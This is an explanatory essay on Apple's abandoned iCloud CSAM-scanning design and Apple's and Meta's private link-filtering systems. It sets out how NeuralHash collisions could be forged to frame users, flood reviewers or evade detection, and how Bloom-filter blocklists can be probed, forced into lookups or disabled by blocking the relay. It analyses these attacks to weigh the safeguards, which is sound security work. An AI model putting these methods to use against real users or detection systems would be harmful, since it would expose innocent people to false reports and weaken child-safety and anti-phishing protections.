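The announcement met immediate resistance. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, called the features a backdoor to increased surveillance and censorship. Apple employees posted more than 800 messages about the plan on an internal Slack channel, and many worried that repressive governments could use the system to look for other material, according to a Reuters report summarised in MacTech's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple regarding child sexual abuse material on iCloud* (2026). In September 2021 Apple delayed the release, saying it would spend additional months collecting input and making improvements.

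Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, on the day it announced new iCloud security features, including an option to encrypt more data end to end so that Apple can't read it. Gizmodo's *Apple Officially Cancels Its Plans to Scan iCloud Photos* quotes Apple's explanation that children can be protected "without companies combing through personal data". Educated Guesswork had suggested in 2021 that Apple might have designed the phone-based check to prepare for this kind of encryption, since Apple could already read iCloud photos and could have scanned them on its servers.

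Apple focused instead on Communication Safety, an opt-in feature that warns children about sexually explicit images. It uses a classifier on the phone, with no list and no server check, and sends Apple nothing. Fooling the classifier would cause a wrong or missing warning but could not get anyone reported to the police.

Apple gave fuller reasons for abandoning the design in 2023, when a child safety group pressed it to explain the decision. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) quotes the reply from Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, who called the design a "hybrid client-server approach". According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), he warned that scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, lead to bulk surveillance, and create demand to search other encrypted messaging systems for other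 kinds of content.

Critics made the last two arguments in 2021, and Apple responded by promising to refuse any request to add other material to the list. By 2023 it treated the pressure to add material as a reason not to build the system. None of the three reasons concerns accuracy. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM* (2026) says NeuralHash "apparently wasn't as good" as PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that other companies use on their servers, but cites no comparison.

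Victims of child abuse have since sued Apple for abandoning the plan. Two women using the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica filed a proposed class action in 2024 on behalf of 2,680 people. They argued that Apple knew about CSAM on iCloud and that its failure to use available detection tools made the product defective. The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud* reports that the plaintiffs estimated damages at up to US$32.8 billion, while MacTech calls the case a US$1.2 billion lawsuit.

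On 13 July 2026 US District Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case under Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post or store. She reasoned that a tool can detect CSAM only by reviewing what users upload, so a duty to use one would treat Apple as the publisher of that material, whether or not Apple knew about the problem. She wrote that federal law doesn't require Apple to look for CSAM and that it was up to lawmakers to change this. The ruling did not depend on whether Apple's design would have worked.

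The dismissal is final in her court, and the plaintiffs said they were considering an appeal. West Virginia's attorney general had a similar lawsuit pending against Apple at the time.

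## Forged matches: could an attacker frame an iPhone user?

Apple's plan put NeuralHash, its perceptual hash, on every iPhone, where anyone could study it. In August 2021 a developer published a working copy, and within about a day other people had produced unrelated pictures with the same hash. Security researchers had warned that an attacker could use such pictures to frame someone. The victim would save harmless-looking photos, the system would count them as known CSAM, and Apple would report the victim.

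Nobody could test this attack on the real system because Apple never launched it. Whether it would have worked depends on four safeguards: the hidden list, the threshold of about 30 matches, the second hash on Apple's servers, and the human reviewers.

### The extraction and Apple's reply

A developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar, apparently a pseudonym, announced the copy on Wednesday 18 August. The code index Ecosyste.ms dates his repository to 15 August. In his announcement, which the forum user iHorseHead reposted in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, Ygvar wrote that Apple had shipped the algorithm under obfuscated names since iOS 14.3. That version came out in December 2020, so NeuralHash had been on people's phones for about eight months.

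According to Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), early tests found that the hash survived resizing and compression but not cropping or rotation. Apple's threat model lists cropping among the changes NeuralHash is designed to tolerate. The early tests may have used heavier crops than Apple had in mind, or the shipped version may not have tolerated cropping as designed.

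The first collision appeared within hours. Lightrun's *Working Collision?* preserves the post, which gives the same 96-bit hash for a photo of a beagle and a second image. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits the collision to Cory Cornelius.

Apple told Motherboard that Ygvar had extracted a generic version of NeuralHash and that the final version would be different. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too, unless Apple redesigned the function first. The final version would not have stayed secret, because Apple had promised to ship it inside the operating system so that researchers could check it.

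### From any collision to a chosen one

To frame a user, an attacker needs an image that matches a hash already on Apple's list. This is harder than finding any two images that collide, because the attacker can choose only one of the images. With an ideal 96-bit hash, a computer that hashed a billion pictures a second and had enough storage would find some colliding pair in about four days. It would need about 2.5 trillion years to match a particular hash.

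NeuralHash is much weaker than that by design. Educated Guesswork explains that similar images must get similar hashes, so a program can move an image towards a chosen hash through small changes. The first collision was probably already of the harder kind. One picture was an ordinary photo and the other was artificial, which suggests that Cornelius made the second to match the first.

Athalye's program, *NeuralHash Collider* (2021), altered a picture of a cat until it had the same hash as the beagle photo. He also reproduced matches that other people had reported for two more pairs of pictures. His repository dates from just after midnight UTC on 19 August, the evening of 18 August in the United States.

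These early forgeries looked odd, so Athalye added an option to make them look "less like glitch art". Later experiments produced matches with only minor visible changes to the starting picture, so a victim might not notice anything wrong. All of Athalye's targets were hashes of harmless pictures, but the program needs only the target's 96-bit hash, not the picture itself, so a listed hash would probably be no harder to match.

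Some collisions occur without an attacker. Roboflow, a company that makes computer-vision software, soon found two pairs of naturally occurring images with identical hashes. If NeuralHash spread pictures evenly over all possible hashes, someone would have to hash about 330 trillion pictures for an even chance of finding one such pair. The hashes of real pictures evidently fall mostly within a small part of that range.

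Framing someone would not depend on an accidental match. Ryan Duff, a researcher who has studied the iPhone for years, told Motherboard that the odds of anyone's own photos matching CSAM were "essentially nil", but that someone else might be able to send them a matching picture.

### Finding a listed hash

The attacker first needs a hash that is on Apple's list, and he can't get one from the encrypted list on his phone. He could send ordinary photos and rely on chance matches, but at the false-match rate Apple measured, he would need about a billion photos to expect 31 matches.

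Educated Guesswork describes two ways a listed hash could still get out. The database could leak, or someone who knows that a particular picture is on the list could compute its hash. The second requires access to illegal material, which should deter most people, but only one person has to do it. Once that person publishes the hash, anyone can try to make an image that matches it without having seen the original picture.

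Apple's rule that two organisations under different governments must submit each hash helps a little, because an attacker who has an illegal picture can't be sure that both have submitted its hash. The attacker could improve the odds by using hashes from several pictures. Apple also planned to update the list only with the operating system, so a leaked hash would stay useful at least until the next update.

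An attacker might need only one listed hash to frame someone. Apple's protocol counts two different photos with the same hash as two matches, so the attacker could make all 31 pictures match that one hash. This would leave an obvious trace, because each voucher contains the photo's hash and Apple would see 31 different pictures with the same one. Burst photos could produce the same pattern, but rarely 31 at a time. Apple's threat model doesn't mention checking for this, though the check would have been easy.

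The hidden list therefore protects well against a stranger with a laptop and poorly against anyone who can get one hash from somebody else.

### Filling the victim's library

Because of the threshold, an attacker would need more than 30 colliding images to fool the system, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). The images also have to reach iCloud Photos, and a picture left in a message thread doesn't. The victim has to save them, so they have to look harmless.

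An attacker with access to the victim's phone or account could add the pictures himself, but then he could use real CSAM, which would pass every check without forgery. Any service that scans uploads has this problem. A better hash can't solve it, because the pictures would be correctly identified and the mistake would be assuming that the victim put them there. Forgery mainly helps an attacker who depends on the victim to save the pictures, or who doesn't want to handle illegal material.

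Apple wrote in *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that "targeted attacks against only specific individuals are not possible" because every iPhone has the same list. This is true of attacks that add entries to the list, but a forger can target one person without changing the list by sending the forged pictures only to that person.

Differences between phones make the attacker's work slightly harder. The system needs an exact match, but Ygvar warned that iPhones with different hardware compute slightly different hashes because rounding errors build up over the network's more than 200 layers. One of Athalye's published examples seems to contain such a difference. The finished picture's hash differs in one bit from the target hash he entered, but on his computer the hash of the picture he was imitating differs from the target in the same bit. If one in five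 forged pictures failed to match for this reason, the attacker would need about 39 pictures instead of 31.

Apple planned to check photos already in an account as well as new ones, so an attacker could add the pictures slowly. Thirty-one pictures isn't many for someone who saves whatever friends send. The threshold makes framing slower and easier to notice, but a patient attacker could get past it.

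### Passing the second hash

The forged pictures would next have to match under the second hash, which is computed from low-resolution copies. Apple did not mention this step in its first announcement. *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), a collection of reactions to the extraction, includes Bruce Schneier's doubt that it was part of the original design. When Apple added or announced the step has no bearing on how well it would have worked.

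The second hash helps only if pictures that fool NeuralHash rarely fool it as well. Producing different codes is not enough. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second function that scrambles NeuralHash's output. Its codes would look unrelated to NeuralHash's, but any two pictures that collided under NeuralHash would also collide under the second function. The blog's guess is that Apple's second hash had a structure similar to NeuralHash's but used different features. It suggests that Apple publish how often the two hashes agree by mistake, which Apple could do without revealing the second one.

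A small test by Roboflow gives some reason to think a second check could catch forged matches. The company ran the first colliding pair through CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with words. CLIP linked the real photo to words about dogs and the artificial image to words such as "generated". However, nobody had designed that image to fool CLIP, and an attacker with access to CLIP could have tried to. Apple's second hash was not public, so a forger would have had to hope that pictures made to fool NeuralHash would fool it too.

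The low-resolution copies may also have worked against him. NeuralHash shrinks every picture to 360 by 360 pixels before hashing it, so his changes only need to survive shrinking to that size. If Apple's copies were smaller, they would lose some of the changes, and the second hash would be computed from an image closer to the original cat.

The strength of this safeguard also depends on how many matches the second hash must confirm, which Apple didn't specify. If an account contains 31 forged pictures and the second hash wrongly confirms each independently with probability $q$, the chance that it confirms at least one is $1-(1-q)^{31}$.

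| Chance $q$ that a forged picture passes | Account reaches a reviewer if one confirmation is enough | Account reaches a reviewer if at least 16 of 31 must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | about 3 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 1% | 27% | about 3 in 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 96% | about 7 in a billion |
| 50% | almost 100% | 50% |

If a single confirmation were enough, even a good second hash would let through many framed accounts. Requiring it to confirm a majority of an account's matches would stop nearly all of them and would reduce recall by almost nothing. If the second hash recognised 90% of genuine copies, an account with 31 real matches would fall short of 16 confirmations only about 7 times in a billion.

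The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the attacker obtained the second hash, or found a type of picture that causes false matches in both functions, all 31 pictures could pass together, and a majority rule would not help.

### Misleading the reviewer

Apple's reviewers make the final decision before a report is filed, and they would not report a user whose matched images were harmless, such as photos of cats. In its FAQ, Apple promises that "system errors or attacks will not result in innocent people being reported to NCMEC".

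Instead of cats, the attacker could start with lawful pictures that a reviewer might mistake for CSAM, such as pornography with adult performers who look young. The mistake is easier to make in a small, blurred copy without context. The victim, knowing the pictures are lawful, would have no reason to delete them.

Apple's published answers don't fully address this objection. In its FAQ, Apple answered a question about parents' photos of their children in the bath by saying that the system looks only for known images. That addresses the concern about ordinary family photos, which would almost never match, but a forged picture does match because the attacker gave it the hash of a known image. The reviewers would have only the low-resolution copy, which may not be enough to judge an ambiguous picture.

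The second hash is a better defense because it should usually reject an ambiguous picture of someone else, which, like a picture of a cat, differs from the listed picture. Reviewers would catch an obviously harmless picture that got past the second hash, so an attacker needs pictures that defeat both safeguards. Making a picture more like the listed one raises the chance that the second hash will confirm it, but lowers the chance that the victim will keep it.

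Experience could make the reviewers less careful. Accidental matches should almost never push an account past the threshold, so nearly every account they see would contain real CSAM. A reviewer who approved everything would rarely be wrong until someone forged matches. Apple could have tested whether reviewers were still checking carefully by adding known forgeries to the queue.

NCMEC could still catch a wrong report by comparing Apple's copies with the original pictures, which it has. David Forsyth, a computer scientist who assessed the design for Apple, wrote that the copy summarises the picture so that law enforcement can tell whether the match is correct. But by then Apple would have disabled the victim's account and told the authorities that the victim collected images of child abuse.

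Successful framing therefore looks unlikely but possible. An attacker would need a leaked hash, a victim who saves dozens of pictures, a second hash that also matches them falsely, and a reviewer who misjudges them. Apple's unqualified promise in the FAQ is too strong for a process that depends on human judgement and on a hash whose error rate Apple never published.

### Wasting the reviewers' time

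An attacker can cause trouble without getting anyone reported. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Motherboard that the only use for forged matches was to "annoy Apple's response team with some garbage images" until Apple filtered them out. Educated Guesswork, however, predicts that human review would prevent most false reports but cope badly with a very large volume.

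An attacker who wants to flood the system doesn't need victims, because he can upload the pictures to his own accounts. He still needs a listed hash and at least 31 pictures in every account. Flooding Google Safe Browsing takes less work per request, because other people's browsers send the requests.

Forged matches that fail at the second hash only take up Apple's computing time. If hashing one small picture takes a hundredth of a second, 31 pictures from each of 10,000 accounts would take a single processor about 52 minutes.

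Forged matches that pass the second hash take up reviewers' time. The table assumes the same 10,000 accounts and five seconds per picture. It also assumes that one confirmation sends an account to review and that reviewers see only the confirmed pictures.

| Share of forged pictures that pass | Accounts reviewed | Pictures viewed | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | about 2,700 | 3,100 | 4 |
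| 10% | about 9,600 | 31,000 | 43 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 310,000 | 431 |

At six hours of viewing a day, the bottom row would take one reviewer 72 working days. A million accounts would take 33 reviewers about a year. A company of Apple's size could afford this, but the extra work would delay real cases, and tired reviewers would make more of the mistakes that framing depends on.

Once it noticed the pattern, Apple could also have replaced the second hash or filtered out the offending pictures. Removing the abused hash from the list or raising the threshold would have been slower, because Apple had built the list and the threshold into the operating system.

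### Evasion when there is an off switch

Extracting NeuralHash also helps people who want to avoid detection, since they can check offline whether a change to a picture alters its hash. Educated Guesswork finds no clear countermeasure in Apple's design. Keeping NeuralHash secret would make evasion harder but would undercut Apple's claim that outsiders could verify what the phone does.

Apple could accept this because a collector could already evade detection just by turning off iCloud Photos. Anyone careful enough to alter thousands of pictures one by one would presumably find that setting first. The design could catch only people who did not know about the scanning or did not bother to avoid it, so the extraction probably reduced its recall only slightly.

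This reasoning fails if scanning is mandatory. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said it was a "profound misunderstanding" to think the system applied to pictures outside iCloud. Educated Guesswork replied that extending it would be fairly easy. Reviewers work from the copy inside the voucher, so Apple doesn't need the original in its cloud. A phone could create vouchers for every picture in its library, or even every picture it displays. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024) write that several governments envisage extending detection to end-to-end encrypted services through local matching against a hashed database.

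Without an off switch, a collector who kept using such a phone would have to alter his pictures to avoid detection, and with white-box access to the hash he could find out which alterations work. An operator could respond by matching hashes that are merely close to a listed one, but this produces more false positives. Imperial College London's *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust* tested another deep perceptual hash and found that altered pictures could escape detection while looking similar to the originals. The loosest matching rules it attacked would falsely flag up to 900 million images a day, or one in five of those sent. Even the strictest would falsely flag almost 45 million, or about one in 100.

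If one harmless photo in 100 produced a false match, a library of 10,000 harmless photos would contain about 100 false matches, more than three times Apple's threshold of 30. To keep the risk of wrongly flagging such a library below one in a trillion, Apple would have to raise the threshold to about 180. A collector with 50 known images and few other photos would then stay well below it.

Mandatory scanning would also make framing easier. If phones created a voucher for every picture they displayed, the victim would no longer have to save anything. Opening a web page or a group chat with 31 forged pictures would be enough to reach the threshold, leaving only the second hash and the reviewers as safeguards.

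## Apple's URL filter: private lookups behind a local filter

The URL filter that Apple opened to app developers with iOS 26 and macOS 26 gives the device the answer to each lookup without letting whoever runs the server see which address the device looked up. Apple's abandoned photo-scanning design would instead have revealed matches to Apple and nothing to the phone. Developers can use the filter to block web addresses across the whole device, for example in a parental-control app. Manual do Usuário's *Wipr 2 expands Safari ad blocking to all other apps* describes Filtr, an ad blocker that uses the filter to block ads in other apps.

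The app's developer, rather than Apple, runs the server used for the check. Apple's developer talk *Filter and tunnel network traffic with NetworkExtension* explains that the developer supplies the blocklist as both a compact filter for the device and a database for the server. The operating system checks the addresses the user opens, and the app never sees them. Because the filter and the database come from the same list, the server check only corrects the filter's mistakes and doesn't independently assess whether a site is harmful.

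### One address from start to finish

Suppose a child opens www.sub1.example.com/a/b/c?id=123#fragment, the example in Apple's *NEURLFilterManager*, on a phone with a parental-control filter.

1. The system derives 48 forms of the address, such as example.com, example.com/a/ and sub1.example.com:443/a/b, much as Safe Browsing derives shorter ones.
2. It checks each form against the compact filter on the device. If none matches, the page loads at once and nothing leaves the phone.
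3. If a form matches, the phone encrypts a query about it with a key that never leaves the phone.
4. The phone adds a token that shows it belongs to an authorised user without showing which one.
5. The query passes through an Apple relay that uses OHTTP, the scheme Chrome uses to hide IP addresses from Google.
6. The developer's server computes an encrypted answer without decrypting the query.
7. The phone decrypts the answer. If the form is in the database, the page fails to load.

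The system checks addresses automatically only for apps that use Apple's own networking functions. According to Apple's *URL filters*, other apps check addresses voluntarily, so a child could get around the filter with a browser that doesn't check them.

### The filter on the device

The compact version is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions each turn an address into a position in the row. To add an address, the developer sets the bits at all its positions to 1. To check an address, the phone reads the bits at that address's positions. If any bit is 0, the address isn't on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the address is probably on the list, but adding other addresses may have set them.

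*Applications to Computing*, a chapter of university course notes, gives an example with three hash functions. The address "verynormalsite.com" matches although nobody added it, because it shares two bits with "totallynotsuspicious.com", which is on the list, and an earlier entry had set its third bit.

A Bloom filter therefore never produces false negatives, but it can produce false positives. text/plain's *First Look*, a blog post by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, mistakenly claims that Bloom filters never produce false positives. He correctly describes the procedure, though, in which an address that doesn't match the filter loads immediately.

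For $n$ entries, $m$ bits and $k$ hash functions, the false-positive rate is approximately

$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

The smallest filter for a given rate has

$$m = -\frac{n \ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}, \qquad k = \frac{m}{n}\ln 2.$$

With one million entries and a 1% false-positive rate, $m$ is about 9.6 million bits, or 1.2 megabytes, and $k$ rounds to 7. The full 32-byte hashes would take 32 megabytes.

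But 1% is the rate for a single check, and the system checks every form of an address. If errors in the 48 checks are independent, the chance that a harmless address like the one above matches at least once is $1 - 0.99^{48}$, or 38%. A developer who wants few lookups therefore needs a larger filter.

| False-positive rate per check | Size for 1 million entries | Hash functions | Harmless addresses with 48 forms that cause a lookup |
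|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 MB | 7 | 38% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 MB | 10 | 5% |
| 0.02% | 2.2 MB | 12 | 1% |
| 0.00002% | 4.0 MB | 22 | 0.001% |

Shorter addresses have fewer forms. Pages on the same site also share many forms, and the phone caches answers from the server, so real filters would cause fewer lookups than the table suggests.

A 4 MB filter (last row) that blocked every match without a server check would wrongly block about 1 address in 100,000, which many ad blockers could accept. Apple still requires developers to set up a lookup server, which makes the verdict exact and lets them withdraw a mistaken entry without waiting for phones to fetch a new filter. Developers can't add new entries this way, because the phone checks with the server only when an address already matches the filter.

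### Looking up a row without revealing which

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a device look up a database entry without the server's operator finding out which one. Educated Guesswork's *ELI15* presents it as one possible way to make Safe Browsing lookups private. Apple's version uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

As a small example, suppose the server's database has four rows, which contain 4, 7, 2 and 9. The phone wants row 2 and has the secret key 997.

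1. The phone writes down 1 for the row it wants and 0 for the others. It hides each number by adding a random multiple of 997 and a small random multiple of 10, and sends the results: 5005, 3002, 8006 and 2004.
2. The server multiplies each number by the content of its row and adds the products: 4 × 5005 + 7 × 3002 + 2 × 8006 + 9 × 2004 = 75,082. It sends this total back.
3. The phone divides 75,082 by 997 and keeps the remainder, 307. The last digit, 7, is the content of row 2.

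The zeros remove the other rows, and the random multiples of 10 never affect the last digit. The method works as long as those multiples add up to less than the key. The toy version isn't secure because anyone could guess such a small key. Real systems similarly hide the numbers behind random noise, but they use lattice-based encryption, which nobody knows how to break in practice.

The server has to include every row in the calculation, because if it skipped a row, the operator would know that the phone hadn't requested it. A larger database therefore makes every lookup slower.

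The toy version also sends one number per row, so a million rows would require a million numbers. *Recent Advances in Private Information Retrieval* (Wu, 2026) requires the data a PIR scheme sends to grow more slowly than the database. One way to achieve this is to arrange the million entries in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. The phone sends 1,000 encrypted numbers to select a column, the server returns 1,000 encrypted totals, one for each row of the grid, and the phone decrypts the one it needs.

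The phone also needs a way to find an address in the server's database. In *Apple’s attempt at system-wide filtering API*, Meshkov explains that the phone computes the address's position in the server's hash table, retrieves several possible entries and checks whether the address is among them. In *Call Me By My Name*, Celi and Davidson instead store the database in a structure, related to the Bloom filter, that allows lookups by name.

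### What a private lookup costs

Meshkov, the chief technology officer of the ad blocker AdGuard, says that each query can be around 30 KB and that a lookup may take over 100 milliseconds even under ideal conditions. A Safe Browsing lookup sends only a few 4-byte prefixes. If all 100 milliseconds were computing time, one server could answer ten lookups a second, and a million phones making 20 lookups a day each would need about 23 servers if the lookups were spread evenly through the day.

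Developers can speed up lookups by splitting the database into shards. The phone then sends the shard's number unencrypted, so the server searches only that shard. Meshkov warns that with enough shards, one might correspond to a single address. With 1,000 shards of equal size, the shard's number reveals about 10 bits of information about the address, compared with 32 bits for a Safe Browsing prefix. Apple lets the developer choose how many shards to use, and Meshkov would like it to set a maximum number or a minimum shard size.

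Newer research aims to make such splitting unnecessary. According to Meta's *How Advanced Browsing Protection Works in Messenger* (2026), lattice-based methods were not practical enough to replace it at Messenger's scale as of March 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's *Update May June 2026* (2026) reports tests of three recent schemes, VIA, InsPIRe and OnionPIRv2, on graphics processors. Speed-ups developed for OnionPIRv2 also worked for VIA.

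### Tokens that prove membership but not identity

The developer wants to answer only authorised users, but a login with every lookup would link the lookups to a person. Privacy Pass separates the login from the lookups. The phone logs in once, receives a batch of signed tokens and uses one for each lookup. The issuer signs the tokens "blind", without seeing them.

Suppose the issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and again keeping the remainder, which gives back the original number.

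The phone picks the token 5 and a random number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7, to the issuer. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer handles 7 and 28, while the lookup server later receives 5 and 14. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

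The IETF (2024) standard also defines tokens that only the holder of the issuer's private key can check. Apple's sample server, *PIR Service Example*, uses publicly checkable tokens.

Meshkov objects that the developer runs both the issuer and the lookup server, so tokens could be linked to users. Blind signing prevents the developer from matching tokens directly, even when it runs both. But a dishonest developer could try to give each user a different signing key or, if few people were using the service, to match login times to lookup times. Protection against the first method depends on whether phones check that everyone receives the same keys. Apple reviews each developer's server configuration before the app can go on sale, but a review can't guarantee how the developer will run the server later.

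### What the filter gives an attacker

Anyone who installs the app can extract its Bloom filter and test addresses against it offline. If no form of a phishing address matches, an attacker knows that the current filter doesn't block it. A match is strong evidence, but not proof, that the address is on the list. The attacker can therefore use the filter as an oracle, just as he can use Safe Browsing's local list.

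A lower false-positive rate makes it easier to recover the list from the filter. Suppose the list consists of one million bare domains, and someone tests all 271 million domains that existed in 2013. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter matches all million listed domains and about 2.7 million others, so only 27% of the matches are correct. At 0.02%, it matches only about 54,000 others, and 95% of the matches are correct. The lower rate requires a larger filter and saves users lookups, but it reveals the list much more accurately. This hardly matters for ad blocking, but a company that sells threat data might not want competitors to copy its list.

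The attacker can resolve the remaining cases with live lookups, either by opening the address or by using Apple's *NEURLFilter*, which lets other apps request a verdict. The developer can't read the queries, so it can't tell that someone is testing phishing addresses. It can only limit how many tokens each account receives.

An attacker can also use the filter to force lookups. Finding a harmless address that matches takes about 100 tries at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 5,000 at 0.02%, or seconds of computing at most. A page that loaded 1,000 such addresses would make a visitor's phone upload about 30 MB of queries. At 100 milliseconds per query, 10,000 visitors would use 278 hours of the developer's server time. This is an estimate, not a measurement from a live filter. A limit on tokens would reduce the load, but a phone that ran out of tokens could no longer check matching addresses.

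Gerbet and colleagues' attack on Chromium's old Bloom filter instead works by getting carefully chosen addresses onto the list. In the worst case, where no two entries share a bit, one million entries with 7 bits each would set 73% of the 9.6 million bits, and the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 11%. The attacker would have to choose all million entries and know the hash functions in advance. Apple's sample code has a "seed", a number that changes the hash functions, so a developer can defeat this attack by picking a new random seed for every version. The new seed doesn't prevent forced lookups, because the attacker can read it from their own copy of the filter.

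### When the lookup fails

Apple lets developers choose what happens when the system can't decide whether to block an address. If an address matches the local filter but the phone can't consult the server, a fail-open filter loads it and a fail-closed filter blocks it, as a developer explains in *URL Filters not activating on iOS 27 beta*, a thread on Apple's forum. Apple's sample code uses fail-open.

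Failing closed is practical only if the filter has a low false-positive rate. During a server outage, a filter with a 1% rate could block 38% of harmless addresses of the same length as Apple's example, while one with a 0.02% rate would block 1%.

If the filter fails open, anyone who can block the phone's access to the relay can disable the filter. An attacker running a public Wi-Fi network could do this, then show visitors a phishing page that is on the list. The user may also do it, on purpose or by accident. In *Wipr 2 uses Apple's new 'URL Filters'*, forum users attribute failures of Filtr to ad-blocking DNS services, which look up domain names for the phone and refuse to resolve Apple's relay domains. A child could perhaps disable a fail-open parental filter by choosing such a service.

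Developers also report that the setting has not always worked as Apple intended. In a 2025 beta, one developer's filter blocked every address after it stopped, even though the developer had chosen fail-open. An Apple engineer replied in *Getting a basic URL Filter to work* that this sounded like a bug, and the developer later reported that it appeared to be fixed. A developer also wrote in the same thread that the filter still broke in 2026 after restarts and system updates. In *URL Filter Network Extension*, another developer reported that blocked sites still loaded with fail-closed on when the phone had trouble connecting to the server. Apple has not confirmed that report. An attacker benefits from any of these failures without studying the filter.

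### The 45-minute minimum

A new entry protects a phone only after the phone downloads a new Bloom filter. Lawrence and Meshkov both give 45 minutes as the shortest interval Apple allows between downloads, and Apple's sample code uses one day. An Apple engineer wrote in 2025 that developers could not trigger a reload manually.

Under the same generous assumptions as for Safe Browsing, if a phishing site lasts 10 minutes, an average of 1 in 9 victims' phones would have the entry in time with a 45-minute update interval, and 1 in 288 with a daily update. Meshkov calls 45 minutes "actually quite good", which makes sense for ad blocking, because an advertising address that works today will probably still work tomorrow. Lawrence lists the same interval as a limitation because he builds protection against phishing and malware.

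Google solved this problem in Chrome by sending a live query for every address not on a safe list. A developer could imitate that on Apple's system by setting every bit of the Bloom filter to 1, so that every address matched. But if each form needed its own 30 KB query, the device would have to upload 1.4 MB for an address with 48 forms before the page could load.

### What the operator can't see

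Lawrence's main objection is that Apple's filter prevents the operator from learning from lookups. The operator of an ordinary reputation service can scan an unfamiliar address when many people suddenly open it, and can rescan popular addresses first. With Apple's filter, the operator receives only encrypted queries. Even if it could read them, it would miss most new threats, because addresses that don't match the local filter never leave the phone.

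The phone also can't send context, such as the addresses that redirected the user to a page. Lawrence points out that these details help against cloaking. Chrome's phishing classifier sends them to Google, though with little success in the 2023 tests.

A lookup returns only yes or no, so a developer using Apple's filter has to either block a suspicious site outright or let it through. The operator can't tell the phone to examine a doubtful page more closely or to show a warning that the user can dismiss. Chrome does both for people with Enhanced Protection. The blocked page also offers no way to report a mistake to the operator.

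Apple has since addressed some of Lawrence's other objections. He had found no way to control which parts of an address the filter evaluates, so a rule could not catch a scam that used the same path on many domains. Apple's documentation now describes settings for selecting those parts and for custom parsing rules.

Apple has also restored some visibility, but only for organisations that manage the device. In *Questions about URL Filter capabilities*, Shay asked in 2025 whether companies could monitor encrypted web addresses. An Apple engineer answered that they could not, and that any reporting would have to respect users' privacy or apply only to managed devices. Apple later added reports of blocked addresses. An Apple engineer explains in *Using URL Filter + Packet Tunnel Provider for blocked URL statistics and App Store approval* that these work only on supervised devices, such as phones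 that a school or employer controls. The reports show a security team which device tried to open a blocked page, but they can't reveal new threats because they cover only addresses already on the list.

Lawrence argues that stolen passwords and files are the most fundamental violation of privacy, so a filter that protects browsing habits but misses more phishing may leave people worse off. He has a professional interest, since Microsoft's competing product relies on lookups the company can read. Still, he calls Apple's design brilliant and says he would want it in parental-control software on his own child's Mac. Parental controls and ad blockers can work from lists that change slowly, but an anti-phishing service needs to find new sites within minutes. A developer who used Apple's filter to block phishing would have to find those sites with its own crawlers, user reports or data from other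 products.

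## Messenger's link warnings: lookups the server cannot read

Apple's filter contacts the server only when an address matches a list on the phone. Messenger, Meta's chat app, has an optional setting that looks up every link the user taps without showing it to the server. Meta's servers can't scan the links in messages directly because Messenger's chats are end-to-end encrypted, which means only the people in a chat can read them.

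Meta calls the feature Safe Browsing, the name Google uses for its own service, and launched it in October 2025, according to Social Media Today. By default, models on the device analyse the links in a chat, with no server check. Users can switch on Advanced Browsing Protection, which adds a server list of millions more potentially malicious sites. Meta described the cryptography behind this option in March 2026.

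### How the two checks combine

Meta says the app runs a lookup each time the user taps a link, and nothing in its description suggests that the lookup depends on the on-device models. The list can therefore catch links the models missed, which a server that only confirms the models' flags can't do.

Meta doesn't explain what happens when the models flag a link that isn't on the list. The warning probably stands. In the default setting a flag is enough for a warning, and a blocklist can't clear a link, because a site may be missing only because nobody has found it yet. If either check is enough for a warning and the two err independently, the combined recall and false-positive rate are

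$$R = 1-(1-r_L)(1-r_S), \qquad F = 1-(1-f_L)(1-f_S).$$

Meta has published no error rates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose people tap a million links, 100 of them malicious. The models have to be strict because nothing removes their false positives, so they catch 30% of malicious links and wrongly flag 1 harmless link in 100,000. The list contains half of the malicious links and wrongly includes harmless links at the same rate. The models alone catch 30 malicious links and cause 10 wrong warnings. Together, the models and the list catch 65 and cause about 20 wrong warnings. If Messenger warned only when the list confirmed a model's flag, it would catch 15.

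If half of 100 malicious links come from attackers who have extracted the models and learned to evade them, the default setting catches 15 of the links, while the advanced setting still catches about 58. The list doesn't help against a new address that Meta hasn't found.

### From a link to a bucket

Like Chrome, the app checks shorter forms of a link's address as well as the full one. For Meta's example link, example.com/a/b/index.html, it checks example.com, example.com/a, example.com/a/b and the full address.

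The server divides its list into buckets, and the app tells it which bucket to return. The bucket number is two bytes of a hash, so there are 65,536 possible buckets and each number reveals at most 16 bits about the link. If the app requested a separate bucket for each of the four forms, it would reveal up to 64 bits, which for a long address might be enough to identify the page. Gerbet and colleagues found the same problem with multiple prefixes in Google's service.

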